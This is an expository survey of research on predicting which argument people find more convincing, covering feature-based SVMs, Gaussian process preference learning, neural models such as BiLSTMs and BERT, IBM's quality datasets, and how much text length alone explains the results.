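length ratio = words in the argument / words in the debate's average argument.

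One feature was the argument's length divided by the average length in its debate, so an argument of 60 words in a debate with an average of 50 has a ratio of 1.2. Another was the share of the debate's most common words that the argument contained. If the list has ten words and the argument uses four, the value is 0.4. The features of both arguments then went into a very small neural network with one hidden layer of two units.

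They first tried 35 features one at a time:

| Accuracy alone | Features |
|---|---|
| About 75% | Length in words |
| 65–70% | Length in sentences; share of the debate's commonest words (as stems or dictionary forms) |
| 60–65% | Share of long words; share of the debate's commonest nouns |
| 55–60% | Share of misspelled words; share of long, rare words |
| 50–55% | Rude words, digits, capitals, linking words and several others |
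| About 50% | Readability, web links, adjectives and adverbs, average word length |
| Below 50% | Punctuation, share of nouns and pronouns |

A feature can have a low figure here even if readers care about it. Few comments contain a web link, for example, so links can't be used to tell the two comments apart in most pairs, even if readers value them highly when they occur. The result for readability is better evidence of whether readers care about it, because every comment has a readability score.

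The best combination of features was length in words, length in sentences, and the shares of common stems, common nouns and long words. Its accuracy in cross-topic evaluation was 76.57%, compared with 75.87% for length in words alone. The other four features therefore added 0.7 percentage points, or about 80 of the 11,650 pairs. Using all 35 features reduced accuracy to 75.42%. The 0.7-point gain may be slightly too high, because Chalaguine and Schulz selected the best of several combinations using the same data on which they report its score.

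Chalaguine and Schulz's results do not support their explanation that so few features succeed because they are measured relative to the debate. Both arguments in a pair come from the same debate, so dividing their lengths by the same average never changes which one is longer. If the average is 50 words, for example, arguments of 60 and 40 words become 1.2 and 0.8. They concede that plain lengths would have given the same results. Their study does show that a model can nearly match the SVM's accuracy without most of its features. This does not mean the SVM itself relied on the same few, because two models can agree with the gold labels equally often and still make different mistakes. On arguments for plastic bottles, evolution and India's potential to lead the world, the two models' scores differ by only a few points, while the BiLSTM's scores differ from both by more.

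The small network was better at finding the best arguments than its accuracy suggests. Chalaguine and Schulz ranked the arguments in six debates by how many comparisons each one won. The network correctly identified the top five arguments in five of the debates. This is possible because one misjudged argument can cause many errors. If a network places the best of five arguments below the next three, it gets three of the ten pairs wrong but still has the right four arguments at the top. The debates with low accuracy had more sarcasm, passive aggression and muddled sentences, which are hard to detect with simple features.

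### A hidden score for each argument

Simpson and Gurevych took a different approach in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*. They kept the hand-made features but changed how the model connects them to people's choices. Their method, Gaussian process preference learning, assumes that each argument has a hidden score f, and that the difference between two scores determines how often one argument beats the other:

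P(i beats j) = Φ((f_i − f_j) / √2).

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In the model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, a reader's impression of an argument is its score plus a random error, and the reader chooses the argument that makes the stronger impression. If each error has a variance of 1, the difference between two impressions has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Even a careful reader can therefore sometimes choose the weaker argument, especially if the scores are close.

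If two arguments have equal scores, each wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring argument wins 76% of the time, which is Φ(0.71). With a gap of 2, it wins 92% of the time, which is Φ(1.41).

The Bradley–Terry model, which Gienapp and colleagues used to rank arguments, makes almost the same assumption. If each argument's strength is e^f, its formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f_i − f_j))).

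| Gap in scores | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 88% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% |

The two columns differ mostly in scale. If the Bradley–Terry gaps are a fifth larger, the columns agree to within about one percentage point, so the choice of curve has little to do with how people judge. The follow-up study, *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, gives a mathematical reason for preferring the normal curve. With that curve, the program can calculate the probability of a win without a further approximation when the scores are uncertain.

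Unlike either formula, the Gaussian process can estimate the score of an argument that nobody has compared with another. It does this by assuming that arguments with similar features have similar scores. Suppose that scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that training has established a score of 1.5 for argument A. A new argument has features similar enough to A's that the model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between their scores. The best estimate of the new score is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

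The model also accounts for this remaining uncertainty. If the argument's score were known to be 1.2, its probability of beating an argument with a known score of 0 would be Φ(1.2 / √2), or 80%. Because the score is uncertain, the formula adds its variance of 0.36 to the 2 under the square root, and the probability falls to Φ(1.2 / √2.36), or 78%. A new argument that resembled nothing in the training data would have an estimated score of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model would give it an even chance of winning.

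Since every argument has one score, the model can't produce a cycle, and swapping the two arguments always reverses its prediction. The same scores rank the arguments, so there is no need to calculate PageRank scores and train a second model on them. The drawback is computing time, which for an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the amount of data, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Simpson and Gurevych avoided this by summarising the score function at a limited number of representative points and updating it from small random batches of pairs. In the follow-up study they used 500 points and batches of 200 pairs.

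### How well the hidden scores predict

On the cleaned pairs, the best version reached an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the SVM. A related Gaussian process that classified pairs directly, without scoring each argument, reached 0.81. Assuming that every argument has a single score therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on these pairs. This is weak evidence that readers judge this way, though, because the cleaning had already removed every pair that contradicted a ranking.

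*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, a study by IBM researchers, reports that rerunning the programs did not reproduce the 0.80 and 0.81. The researchers told Simpson and Gurevych, who had not solved the problem by the time the study appeared. The 0.80 version adjusts the importance of each feature during training. A simpler version, which sets these values by a rule of thumb, scores 0.79 in the IBM comparison, so the disputed figures matter little. A larger concern is that the simpler version got only 71% of pairs right on IBM's own collection, where the two arguments are much closer in length.

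The improvement in ranking looks much larger. Simpson and Gurevych's best rank correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.47 when they ran the 2016 study's SVM themselves, a gain of 0.20. This comparison is fairer than one with the 0.40 reported in 2016, because that figure pools all the topics, while Simpson and Gurevych's correlations seem to be averages over topics. They do not state how they averaged, but their significance tests appear to compare results topic by topic.

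Some of that gain may also come from the training data rather than the model. The Gaussian process learned from the pairs, but the SVM learned to predict PageRank scores, which Potash and colleagues had found to be a worse target than win rates. Training an SVM on win rates would help separate the two explanations.

The method's main advantage was that it did not need cleaned training data. Simpson and Gurevych trained it on a sample of raw votes, with one vote per pair and no MACE, and it still matched the cleaned gold labels used for testing on 77% of pairs, more than the SVM or the BiLSTM did with the same votes. A careless vote does limited damage because the model allows for some wrong votes and shares information between similar arguments.

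The follow-up study used the same sample to test what the noise consists of. One model treated differences between workers as errors, estimated each worker's accuracy and then fitted a Gaussian process to the resulting scores. It matched 75% of the gold labels. Another model allowed workers to have consistent tastes of their own and matched 79%, two percentage points more than the original method. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* reports "a benefit to modelling individual workers". The two models also differ in other ways, so the four-point gap does not isolate the effect of allowing for taste. But the result fits the concern that MACE and similar methods treat honest disagreement as carelessness.

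Simpson and Gurevych also ran a simulation in which they started the model with very few labelled pairs and repeatedly added labels for the pairs whose predictions were least certain. After 100 labels its accuracy was 70%, and the SVM and BiLSTM learned more slowly. Those labels covered less than 1% of the cleaned pairs, but they raised accuracy well over halfway from chance to the model's best score. So a few broad properties of the text are probably enough to predict which argument people find more convincing in a large share of the pairs.

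The model was also less certain on the pairs it got wrong. Simpson and Gurevych measured this by entropy and report an average of 2.443 for the errors. The entropy of a choice between two options is at most 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural units, so the number must measure something else or contain a mistake. It is therefore safer to rely on the direction of the finding than on its size. The finding also doesn't show that the model was uncertain about the same pairs as people. A model is uncertain when an argument's features differ from those in its training data or when the two arguments' scores are close, while readers may disagree because they value different things.

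### Mistakes that people would not make

The features that mattered most in the Gaussian process are harder to identify than those in the five-feature model. Each feature has a length-scale, which sets how much two arguments can differ on that feature before the model stops predicting similar scores for them. A short length-scale means that small differences matter. When Simpson and Gurevych tuned the length-scales, a very large number stayed close to their starting values. Those features may carry little information, or there may have been too little data to tell, which is quite plausible with 32,000 features and 1,052 arguments.

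The model did best when it combined the linguistic features with word embeddings averaged over all the words in an argument. With linguistic features alone, it underrated several arguments that made a logical point but contained spelling and grammar mistakes, and overrated some that were free of mistakes but did not clearly take a side. With embeddings alone, it overrated comments full of exclamation marks and capitals, which an average of word meanings barely reflects.

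In UKPConvArg1, careless spelling probably goes with weak arguments on average, so a model that penalises it will agree with people more often than not. Readers may dislike bad spelling too, but they can still judge the point being made, as four of the five workers did with the "cuhz" comment. None of the features measures whether a number supports the conclusion, or whether the conclusion is the one under debate. The model can use only the signs that usually accompany a good point, so it cannot correct for them when they are misleading.

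More powerful text models do not necessarily solve this problem. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* describes the same failure in a neural network trained on large amounts of text before it was trained on labelled arguments. On a proposal to ban fossil fuels, the annotators preferred a comment about acid rain that misspelled "makes" and "worse". With high confidence, the network selected a tidier comment about opening the market to other sources of energy. The IBM researchers found that the network tended to fail when an argument was more persuasive than its phrasing suggested.

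### Feature models since then

Researchers still use hand-made features, partly because they show what a prediction is based on. *Persuasion Index* groups its features into 15 dimensions drawn from theories of persuasion. On four datasets, models built on them performed about as well as a fine-tuned neural network and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and sometimes better. One of the clearest results was unexpected, as language meant to engage the reader consistently lowered a text's predicted persuasiveness. The study suggests that this effect may depend on the audience and the setting. An accuracy score alone would not show this pattern, although a weight in such a model still describes a correlation and not why any reader was persuaded.

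*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) uses a large language model to rate each text on qualities such as how interesting it is and how likely people are to share it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses these ratings as features to predict whether a post on ChangeMyView changed someone's mind. The ratings are much closer to what a reader might care about than a count of exclamation marks is. They are also harder to check than a count, which anyone can repeat, because it isn't known how the language model arrives at them.

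## Neural models and larger datasets

The neural network in the 2016 study, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), took only the words of the two arguments as input. It had no list of features, so it had to learn from the training pairs how to tell the arguments apart.

### One probability from two arguments

Habernal and Gurevych joined the two arguments into a single text and fed it to a neural network. The network replaces each word with its embedding, a list of 300 numbers, and reads the text one word at a time, updating a memory, which is another list of numbers. At each word, learned "gates" with values between 0 and 1 set how much of the memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. A gate value of 0.9 keeps 90% of a stored number at each word, so only 12% is left after 20 words. To use something from the start of a 100-word argument, the network has to learn to keep some gates very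 close to 1.

A BiLSTM consists of two such networks, one reading the words from first to last and the other from last to first. Each produces 64 numbers, which makes 128 for the pair of arguments. The model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ, which Habernal and Gurevych also used to weight pairs, then turns the total into a probability. If the total is 0.8, for example, σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model gives Argument 1 a 69% chance of being more convincing and picks it.

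During training, the error on each pair is −ln(probability given to the correct answer). In this example it is 0.37 if the gold label is Argument 1 and 1.17 if it is Argument 2, so the error is largest when the model gives a high probability to the wrong answer. Training adjusts the weights and word embeddings to reduce the average error. A network of this size can easily memorise a thousand arguments. To discourage that, Habernal and Gurevych dropped a random half of the 128 numbers at each training step and stopped after five passes through the data.

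The BiLSTM's accuracy was 0.76 and the SVM's was 0.78, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The BiLSTM did better on 10 of the 32 topics and was 11 points ahead on arguments for evolution. For ranking, Habernal and Gurevych replaced the BiLSTM's sigmoid with a plain numerical output. Its rank correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the SVM.

The result was still of interest because the BiLSTM needed only word embeddings and labelled pairs, with no hand-made features. To calculate the SVM's features, a researcher has to run several other language programs, most of which work for only one language. The BiLSTM was also a basic version of its kind, and Habernal and Gurevych expected newer designs to do better. However, its 128 numbers have no names, so nobody can look up whether one of them stands for spelling or for evidence.

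### Adding up the words

The next improvement came from a simpler network. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, used Siamese networks, which encode the two arguments separately with the same weights and then compare them. Their first version used a BiLSTM as the encoder and did slightly worse than the 2016 model. Their second version just added up the word embeddings:

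argument = (e₁W + e₂W + … + eₙW) / 100,

where e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the argument's words and W is a learned table of weights that adapts the embeddings to the task. Dividing by 100 keeps the numbers small. The model places the two sums side by side and turns them into a probability with a weighted total and a sigmoid, as the BiLSTM does.

| Model | Accuracy on the cleaned pairs |
|---|---|
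| Siamese BiLSTM | 0.742 |
| BiLSTM (2016) | 0.757 |
| SVM (2016) | 0.781 |
| Siamese network with added embeddings | 0.825 |

In the winning model, every step between the embeddings and the sigmoid is a weighted sum, so the calculation reduces to 600 weights, 300 for each argument, and a constant. In effect, each word adds a fixed number of points, wherever it appears in the argument.

Such a model can't tell these two sentences apart:

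- Uniforms reduce bullying but do not reduce choice.
- Uniforms reduce choice but do not reduce bullying.

The first is a reason to have school uniforms and the second is a reason not to. Suppose the model gives "bullying" 0.5 points, "choice" 0.3, "reduce" 0.2, "not" −0.1 and every other word 0. Both sentences score 0.5 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If they formed a pair, the model would give the same answer whichever came first, so it would be right in only one of the two orders. It has the same problem with anything else that depends on how words combine, such as whether a statistic supports the claim next to it.

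The model gets 82.5% of these pairs right without using word order, but this doesn't show that readers ignore it. Two real comments on a topic nearly always differ in vocabulary, and the words alone can indicate whether a comment gives examples, insults someone or goes off topic. A sum, unlike an average, also grows with the number of words, so the model can detect length, which predicts the labels well on its own.

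Potash and colleagues note that facts presumably depend on how words combine, and attribute the result to the weakness of existing methods for modelling this. That was a reasonable guess in 2017, because the BiLSTM had to learn how word order matters from only about a thousand arguments. But in 2019 BERT, a much more powerful network that also uses word order, reached only 0.83 on the same pairs. Either the order of words seldom matters in this collection, or the labels are too noisy for any model to score much higher. In both cases, accuracy on UKPConvArg1 is a poor test of whether a model follows an argument.

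Potash and colleagues also tried to give their model some factual knowledge. In their most elaborate version, the program compares an argument with a set of Wikipedia articles, gives the most similar articles the most weight, and adds their weighted sum to its representation of the argument. Accuracy was 0.821 with 30 articles picked by hand to suit the debates and 0.818 with about 38,000 random articles. The researchers conclude that Wikipedia can provide useful knowledge, and the versions that used it did score highest on some topics. On average, though, these versions did no better than the model without Wikipedia, and accuracy was barely higher with relevant articles than with random ones, so the program is unlikely to have been checking facts.

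### IBM's two ways of asking

Toledo and colleagues at IBM wanted to judge arguments for Speech by Crowd, a service that collects arguments from the public and turns the best into a speech. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), they gathered 6,257 arguments, each 8 to 36 words long, from debating clubs and from people who attended the service's trial events. The arguments covered both sides of 11 subjects, such as flu vaccination and doping in sport.

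The researchers collected pointwise and pairwise judgements, with 15 to 17 annotators for each item. In the pointwise task, annotators put their own opinion aside and said whether they would recommend the argument, as it stood, to a friend preparing a speech. An argument's score was the share who said yes. In the pairwise task, annotators saw two arguments for the same side and predicted which one most people would prefer.

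Agreement looked much better for pairs, with an average kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.1 for single arguments. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Toledo and colleagues had picked about 14,000 pairs whose pointwise scores differed by at least 0.2, to make a clear winner likely. They also dropped annotators whose kappa on the pairs was below 0.15, or who failed too many test questions. The expected answers to those questions came from earlier annotators' verdicts, so this check could remove people with unusual taste as well as careless ones. In the pointwise task, the test questions were only about which side an argument was on.

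The majority preferred the argument with the higher pointwise score in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of those whose scores differed by more than 0.5. This is well above chance, so the two methods measure something in common. They still disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, even though the researchers had left out the closest ones.

To see whether the verdicts were repeatable, the researchers had 500 pairs judged again a few months later. The share of votes for the first argument correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds. For single arguments they split the existing votes into two halves, and the scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.53. Half the votes give a noisier score, however. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation for twice as many votes:

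2 × 0.53 / (1 + 0.53) = 0.69.

This closes more than half of the gap. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of pairs, since the 500 pairs came from a cleaned set of 9,100 in which at least 70% of annotators agreed on the winner of each pair.

### From yes/no votes to a score

Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, extended the pointwise method to 30,497 arguments for and against 71 proposals, such as abolishing capital punishment. Crowd workers wrote most of them, in 35 to 210 characters each, and earned extra for good ones. Ten annotators judged each argument. Regardless of their own opinion, they said whether they would recommend that a friend use it "as is" in a speech on the topic, which was nearly the same question as before. The annotators came from a group of 600 who had tended to agree with others in earlier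 tasks.

The simplest score is the share of annotators who say yes. Gretz and colleagues compared it with two alternatives that give more say to reliable annotators. The first is a weighted average:

score = total reliability of those who said yes / total reliability of everyone who voted.

An annotator's reliability is their average kappa with the other annotators who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. The second alternative is the probability that MACE, the method used on the 2016 votes, assigns to "yes".

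Suppose six of ten annotators say yes. Four of those six have a reliability of 0.2, and the other six annotators have 0.1. The weighted average is (4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1) / (1.0 + 4 × 0.1) = 1.0 / 1.4, or 0.71.

For MACE, suppose the four more reliable annotators know the true answer 40% of the time, the others know it 20% of the time, and all of them otherwise choose at random. A vote from the first group is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7, which favours its answer by 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. A vote from the others favours its answer by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If yes and no are equally likely at the outset, the odds of a true "yes" are

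(2.33⁴ × 1.5²) / 1.5⁴ = 13.2 to 1,

which is a probability of 0.93. The same votes therefore give 0.60 as a simple share, 0.71 as a weighted average and 0.93 with MACE.

The weighted average of 0.71 means that opinion is divided but leans towards yes, while the MACE score of 0.93 means that "yes" is very probably the true answer. If 70% of people would recommend an argument, its weighted average stays near 0.7 as more people vote, but its MACE score approaches 1. In the IBM data, most MACE scores are close to 0 or 1, while the weighted averages are spread more evenly. The weighted average suits convincingness better because convincingness varies by degree and between readers, and Gretz and colleagues leaned towards it for a similar reason.

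They checked both scores against new pairwise judgements, leaving out pairs on which fewer than 70% of the annotators agreed. The table shows how often the annotators preferred the argument with the higher score.

| Gap between the two scores | Weighted average | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 66% | 64% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 74% | 77% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 90% | 81% |
| Over 0.75 | 100% | 88% |

A large gap in the weighted average is more dependable than a large gap under MACE, but much rarer. Fewer than 1% of pairs had a weighted-average gap above 0.75, compared with 19.5% under MACE. When the two methods ranked a pair differently, annotators agreed with MACE 55% of the time. Both methods did better than the simple share of yes votes, so taking reliability into account helped, but neither was clearly better than the other.

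### Fine-tuning BERT

BERT starts with knowledge of language that the earlier networks lacked. Its developers trained it on large amounts of text to guess hidden words and to tell whether one sentence followed another. It has 12 layers, and each layer recalculates the numbers for every word using all the other words and their positions. "Bullying" therefore gets different numbers in the two sentences about uniforms.

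Fine-tuning means continuing this training on a new task. Toledo and colleagues fed BERT two arguments at a time, with a marker at the start and another between them, and trained it to pick the more convincing argument from the 768 numbers it produced for the opening marker. After three passes through the data, its accuracy was 0.80 on IBM's own pairs, compared with 0.71 for Simpson and Gurevych's Gaussian process. The two arguments in each pair are close in length, which makes this gain more informative than the small one on UKPConvArg1.

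Gretz and colleagues trained BERT to score single arguments. The model takes a weighted sum of the opening marker's numbers and passes it through a sigmoid, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce the squared difference between this score and the annotators' score. If the annotators' score is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.5, the squared difference is 0.04. They used arguments about 49 proposals for training and 7 for choosing settings, then tested on the remaining 15. The table gives Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves and not just their order.

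| Method | Weighted average | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SVM for scores, using the 1,000 commonest words | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| BiLSTM | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| BERT without fine-tuning, plus a small trained network | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned BERT that also sees the proposal | 0.52 | 0.53 |

BERT's correlation of 0.52 is modest partly because the annotators' scores are noisy. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten votes per argument into two sets of five, the weighted averages correlated at only 0.42. If annotators are roughly interchangeable, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that even a perfect predictor of average opinion would correlate with the ten-vote score at only about 0.77. One extra annotator would reach about 0.27, and the average of five extra annotators about 0.50. By this rough estimate, BERT predicted the score about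 as well as five or six more people would have.

By the same estimate, the SVM, whose only input is which common words an argument contains, also did better than a single annotator, with a score of 0.32. Such a comparison therefore proves little, because, as with the 2016 labels, a program can predict the majority's view better than individual people can without reading arguments the way they do.

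BERT was best at separating very good arguments from very bad ones. On the top and bottom tenths of the test set, its correlation rose to between 0.71 and 0.73. A wider range of scores raises a correlation in any case, but much of what BERT learned also seems to have been how to recognise the extremes. One argument near the bottom of the scale, "i think the same as you, they should ban", scored 0.09.

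BERT had no such lead on the 2016 rankings, where its best Spearman correlation was 0.63, lower than that of the Gaussian process and of a later model built on added word embeddings. Gretz and colleagues point out that the 2016 scores come from pairwise judgements, which suits methods that train on pairs. The result still fits the evidence that being able to use word order helps a model little on UKPConvArg1.

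### Recommending is not the same as being convinced

The IBM scores measure something different from the 2016 labels. Annotators answered yes or no to "Would you recommend this argument for a speech?", so two arguments can both get ten yes votes even if every annotator finds one of them more convincing. The question is also about usefulness for a particular purpose. A comment with a strong point and clumsy wording might win a comparison of convincingness but be hard to use in a speech without editing. Toledo and colleagues expected their annotators to favour concise arguments and mark down typing mistakes, even though spelling makes no difference when an argument is spoken.

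The recommendation score reflects persuasiveness to some extent. Gretz and colleagues asked three experts to rate 100 of the arguments from 1 to 3 on ten aspects of quality. The top and bottom fifths of the arguments differed most in relevance to the issue (by 0.72 points) and in effectiveness at persuading (by 0.64). But an argument can also score badly for being off the point or unfit to read aloud. A model that predicts these scores well therefore predicts argument quality in this wider sense, and its correlation can't be compared with an accuracy on UKPConvArg1.

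### What replaced these models

Researchers first improved on the BiLSTM and BERT results with better pretrained networks of the same kind. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Interaction for Argument Post Quality Assessment*, used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and added a second training goal. Their method sorts each batch of arguments by score and divides it into four groups. For each of the two middle groups, it trains the network to represent the group's arguments similarly to one another and differently from those in the other groups. The method beat the earlier ones on the Gretz data, including on arguments of similar quality, where two GPT-3.5 models did less well.

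Most work has since moved to large language models that follow written instructions. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had nine of these models choose between arguments from both IBM collections without training them on the labels. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 46 tasks, one of which uses the Gretz data.

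Training on labelled arguments can still help. One *ArgBench* task is to rate arguments as low, average or high on various aspects of quality. Without training for this task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored 0.50 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three labels equally. The best of the smaller, openly available models reached 0.56 after fine-tuning on the task's examples, but some others stayed below 0.40.

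## Text length and other shortcuts

A simple way to predict which of two arguments people will find more convincing is to pick the longer one. This rule, called the length baseline, needs no training and ignores what the words mean. Potash and colleagues tested it in the 2017 study that introduced the model with added word embeddings. It was right on 77.3% of the cleaned pairs in UKPConvArg1, compared with 78.1% for the SVM and 75.7% for the BiLSTM.

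Length also ranked arguments slightly better than the SVM, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.425 against 0.402. The gap is wider when the coefficient is averaged over topics, as Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues reported it in *Are You Convinced?* (2019). Length then reached 0.62 and the SVM 0.48. Simpson and Gurevych's Gaussian process reached 0.67, so length alone matches most of its large lead over the SVM. IBM's BERT models, at 0.59 to 0.63, did about as well as length. The newer models do have higher Pearson correlations, at 0.44 to 0.49 against 0.33 for length.

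### Rules that turn out to measure length

Potash and colleagues had not planned to test length. They began with metric entropy, a measure of how random a text looks, which had helped to predict which tweets would be deleted:

metric entropy = H / n, where H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

Here n is the number of characters in the text, and p(c) is the share of them that are c. Picking the argument with the lower metric entropy was right on 77.2% of pairs. But H hardly varies between English texts, because they all use letters in similar proportions. For example, a 100-character argument with an H of 4.1 has a metric entropy of 0.041, and a 400-character argument with an H of 4.3 has a metric entropy of 0.011. Nearly all of the difference comes from dividing by n. The ranking results confirm this, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.227 for H alone, 0.422 for metric entropy and 0.425 for length.

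Their other rule compared each argument with Wikipedia, on the theory that a convincing argument would resemble factual, well-written text. The program adds up the embeddings of the words in each argument and article, which gives one list of numbers per text. To measure how similar an argument is to an article, it multiplies the numbers in the same positions in their lists and adds up the products. The argument's score is its total similarity to all the articles. Picking the argument with the higher score was right on 76.3% of pairs with 30 articles the researchers chose to suit the debates, and on 76.4% with about 38,000 random articles.

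The formula explains why the choice of articles made no difference:

a·w₁ + a·w₂ + … = a·(w₁ + w₂ + …).

The program merges the articles into one fixed list of numbers before comparing anything with them, so it can't check a claim against any particular article. As in the model with added embeddings, each word adds a fixed number of points. If most words add a positive number, longer arguments get higher scores. That would also explain why this rule and the length baseline did well on much the same topics, which puzzled Potash and colleagues. The two methods' accuracies on the 32 topics correlated at 0.92.

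### Is the SVM a length detector?

The same comparison gave a correlation of 0.96 between length and the SVM's output. Potash and colleagues concluded that most of the SVM's predictive power comes from length. The SVM could have detected length through its features, because a longer argument contains more long words and more of the thousands of words and grammar patterns whose presence the SVM records.

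However, a correlation between accuracies shows that two methods do well on the same topics, even if they choose different arguments. In a hypothetical example with two topics of ten pairs each, length gets only pair 1 wrong on topic A, and the SVM gets only pair 2 wrong. On topic B, length gets pairs 1 to 3 wrong and the SVM gets pairs 4 to 6 wrong. Both methods are 90% accurate on A and 70% accurate on B, so their accuracies correlate perfectly, but they choose different arguments in 8 of the 20 pairs.

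The 0.96 is still evidence of a link. If some topics were just harder for every method, length should correlate well with the other models too, but it correlated at only 0.51 with the BiLSTM and 0.20 with the Siamese BiLSTM. Chance also limits how high the figure could go if the mistakes were unrelated. With about 364 pairs per topic, luck alone moves a measured accuracy by roughly 2.2 percentage points, while the SVM's accuracies vary between topics by about 6.2 points (both are standard deviations). Even if the two methods had the same true accuracy on every topic, unrelated mistakes would limit the expected correlation to about

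(6.2² − 2.2²) / 6.2² = 0.87.

The methods' mistakes therefore probably overlap. Some of the overlap could come from faulty gold labels, since every method that gives the better answer is then marked wrong.

To settle the matter, a researcher would need to compare individual decisions, especially on the pairs where people chose the shorter argument. There are about 2,600 of these, and the length baseline gets all of them wrong. The published accuracies are compatible with very different results:

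| SVM's accuracy where the longer argument won | SVM's accuracy where the shorter one won | How often the SVM picks the longer argument |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 99% |
| 90% | 38% | 84% |
| 78% | 78% | 65% |

Every row gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%. In the top row, the SVM is effectively just detecting length, while in the bottom row it is equally accurate whichever argument is longer. The count would not be difficult, since the SVM's code and data are public.

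In *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, Simpson and Gurevych examined by hand 40 pairs of arguments that only one of their two models, an SVM and a Gaussian process, judged correctly. Both models misjudged arguments that were very short, or long and complex, and the SVM also made mistakes on arguments with few verbs. Among the worst ranking errors, the arguments underrated only by the SVM often contained exclamation marks or common spelling errors. So the SVM does respond to more than length, but a few dozen errors can't show how often these other properties decide the outcome.

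### Fair proxy or cause?

Length may predict people's choices because readers value facts and reasons, and a longer argument has room for more of them. Potash and colleagues explain their result this way, and the most common reason crowd workers gave for a choice was that the argument contained more information.

Length also helps predict expert judgements. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, predicted three experts' scores, from 1 to 3, for 304 of the debate comments. Always predicting the average gave a mean error of 0.45 for overall quality. A model that used only length features, such as the number of words and the number of words per sentence, reduced the error to 0.36. A model with seven further types of feature did no better, at 0.37.

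Wachsmuth and Werner accept that "quality may require some words", but they regard the result as a sign of bias that casts doubt on the experts' scores. Their detailed results offer some support for the other explanation, that longer comments tend to be better argued. Of the 15 aspects of quality the experts scored, length was most useful for predicting whether the premises gave enough support to the conclusion, where it cut the error by 23%, and least useful for predicting clarity, where it cut the error by 5%. One would expect roughly this pattern if longer comments really did offer more support, whereas the effect should be more even if long comments simply impressed the experts. However, clarity was hard to predict from any of the features, which may explain part of the gap.

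They also found that the full model's error for overall quality stayed at 0.37 when they removed the length features. The remaining features must carry much the same information, so a researcher can't stop a model from using length just by deleting the word count.

Counting reasons would help to separate a proxy from a cause. Suppose people choose the longer argument in 77 of 100 pairs, divided as follows:

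| The longer argument has | Pairs | People choose the longer one |
|---|---|---|
| More reasons | 80 | 70 |
| As many reasons | 10 | 5 |
| Fewer reasons | 10 | 2 |

Length predicts 77% of these choices, but it makes no difference when both arguments give the same number of reasons, so here it would be a proxy for the number of reasons. If people chose the longer argument in nine of the ten pairs in the middle row, length would seem to matter in itself.

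Even that would not be conclusive, because people who care about a subject may write both more and better. A researcher can avoid this problem by padding an argument, or shortening it without removing any of its reasons, and checking whether readers and the model change their choices in the same way. The same test suits language-model judges, since *CLEAR* (2025) notes that large language models tend to prefer longer texts.

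### Pairs of similar length

Another approach is to pair arguments of similar length, so that a model gains little from using length as a shortcut. Gleize and colleagues did this with IBM-EviConv, a set of 5,697 pairs of Wikipedia sentences that give evidence on debatable proposals. The longer sentence in each pair is at most 30% longer than the other. Wikipedia's editing also makes spelling and style more uniform, and because every sentence is evidence, a model can't succeed by telling evidence from bare claims. Ten crowd workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if at least 60% chose the same sentence.

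In nearly half the pairs, the two sentences support opposite sides, which does not happen in UKPConvArg1. Readers' own opinions could therefore have more influence, but the researchers' model did about equally well on both kinds of pair.

The model is a Siamese network. A BiLSTM with attention, which gives some words more weight than others, processes each sentence separately and gives it a score. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the two scores into a probability that one sentence is more convincing than the other. Like Simpson and Gurevych's Gaussian process, the network can therefore rank single arguments even though it trains on pairs.

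| Method | UKPConvArg1 | IBM-EviConv |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer argument | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian process that scores arguments | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process that classifies pairs | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Siamese network | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The Siamese network beats the length baseline by only four percentage points on UKPConvArg1 but by 20 on IBM-EviConv, so there it must have learned something besides length about what people prefer. There is probably room for improvement, because in a pilot study the crowd and IBM's in-house experts agreed on 84% of the pairs for which both groups had a clear preference.

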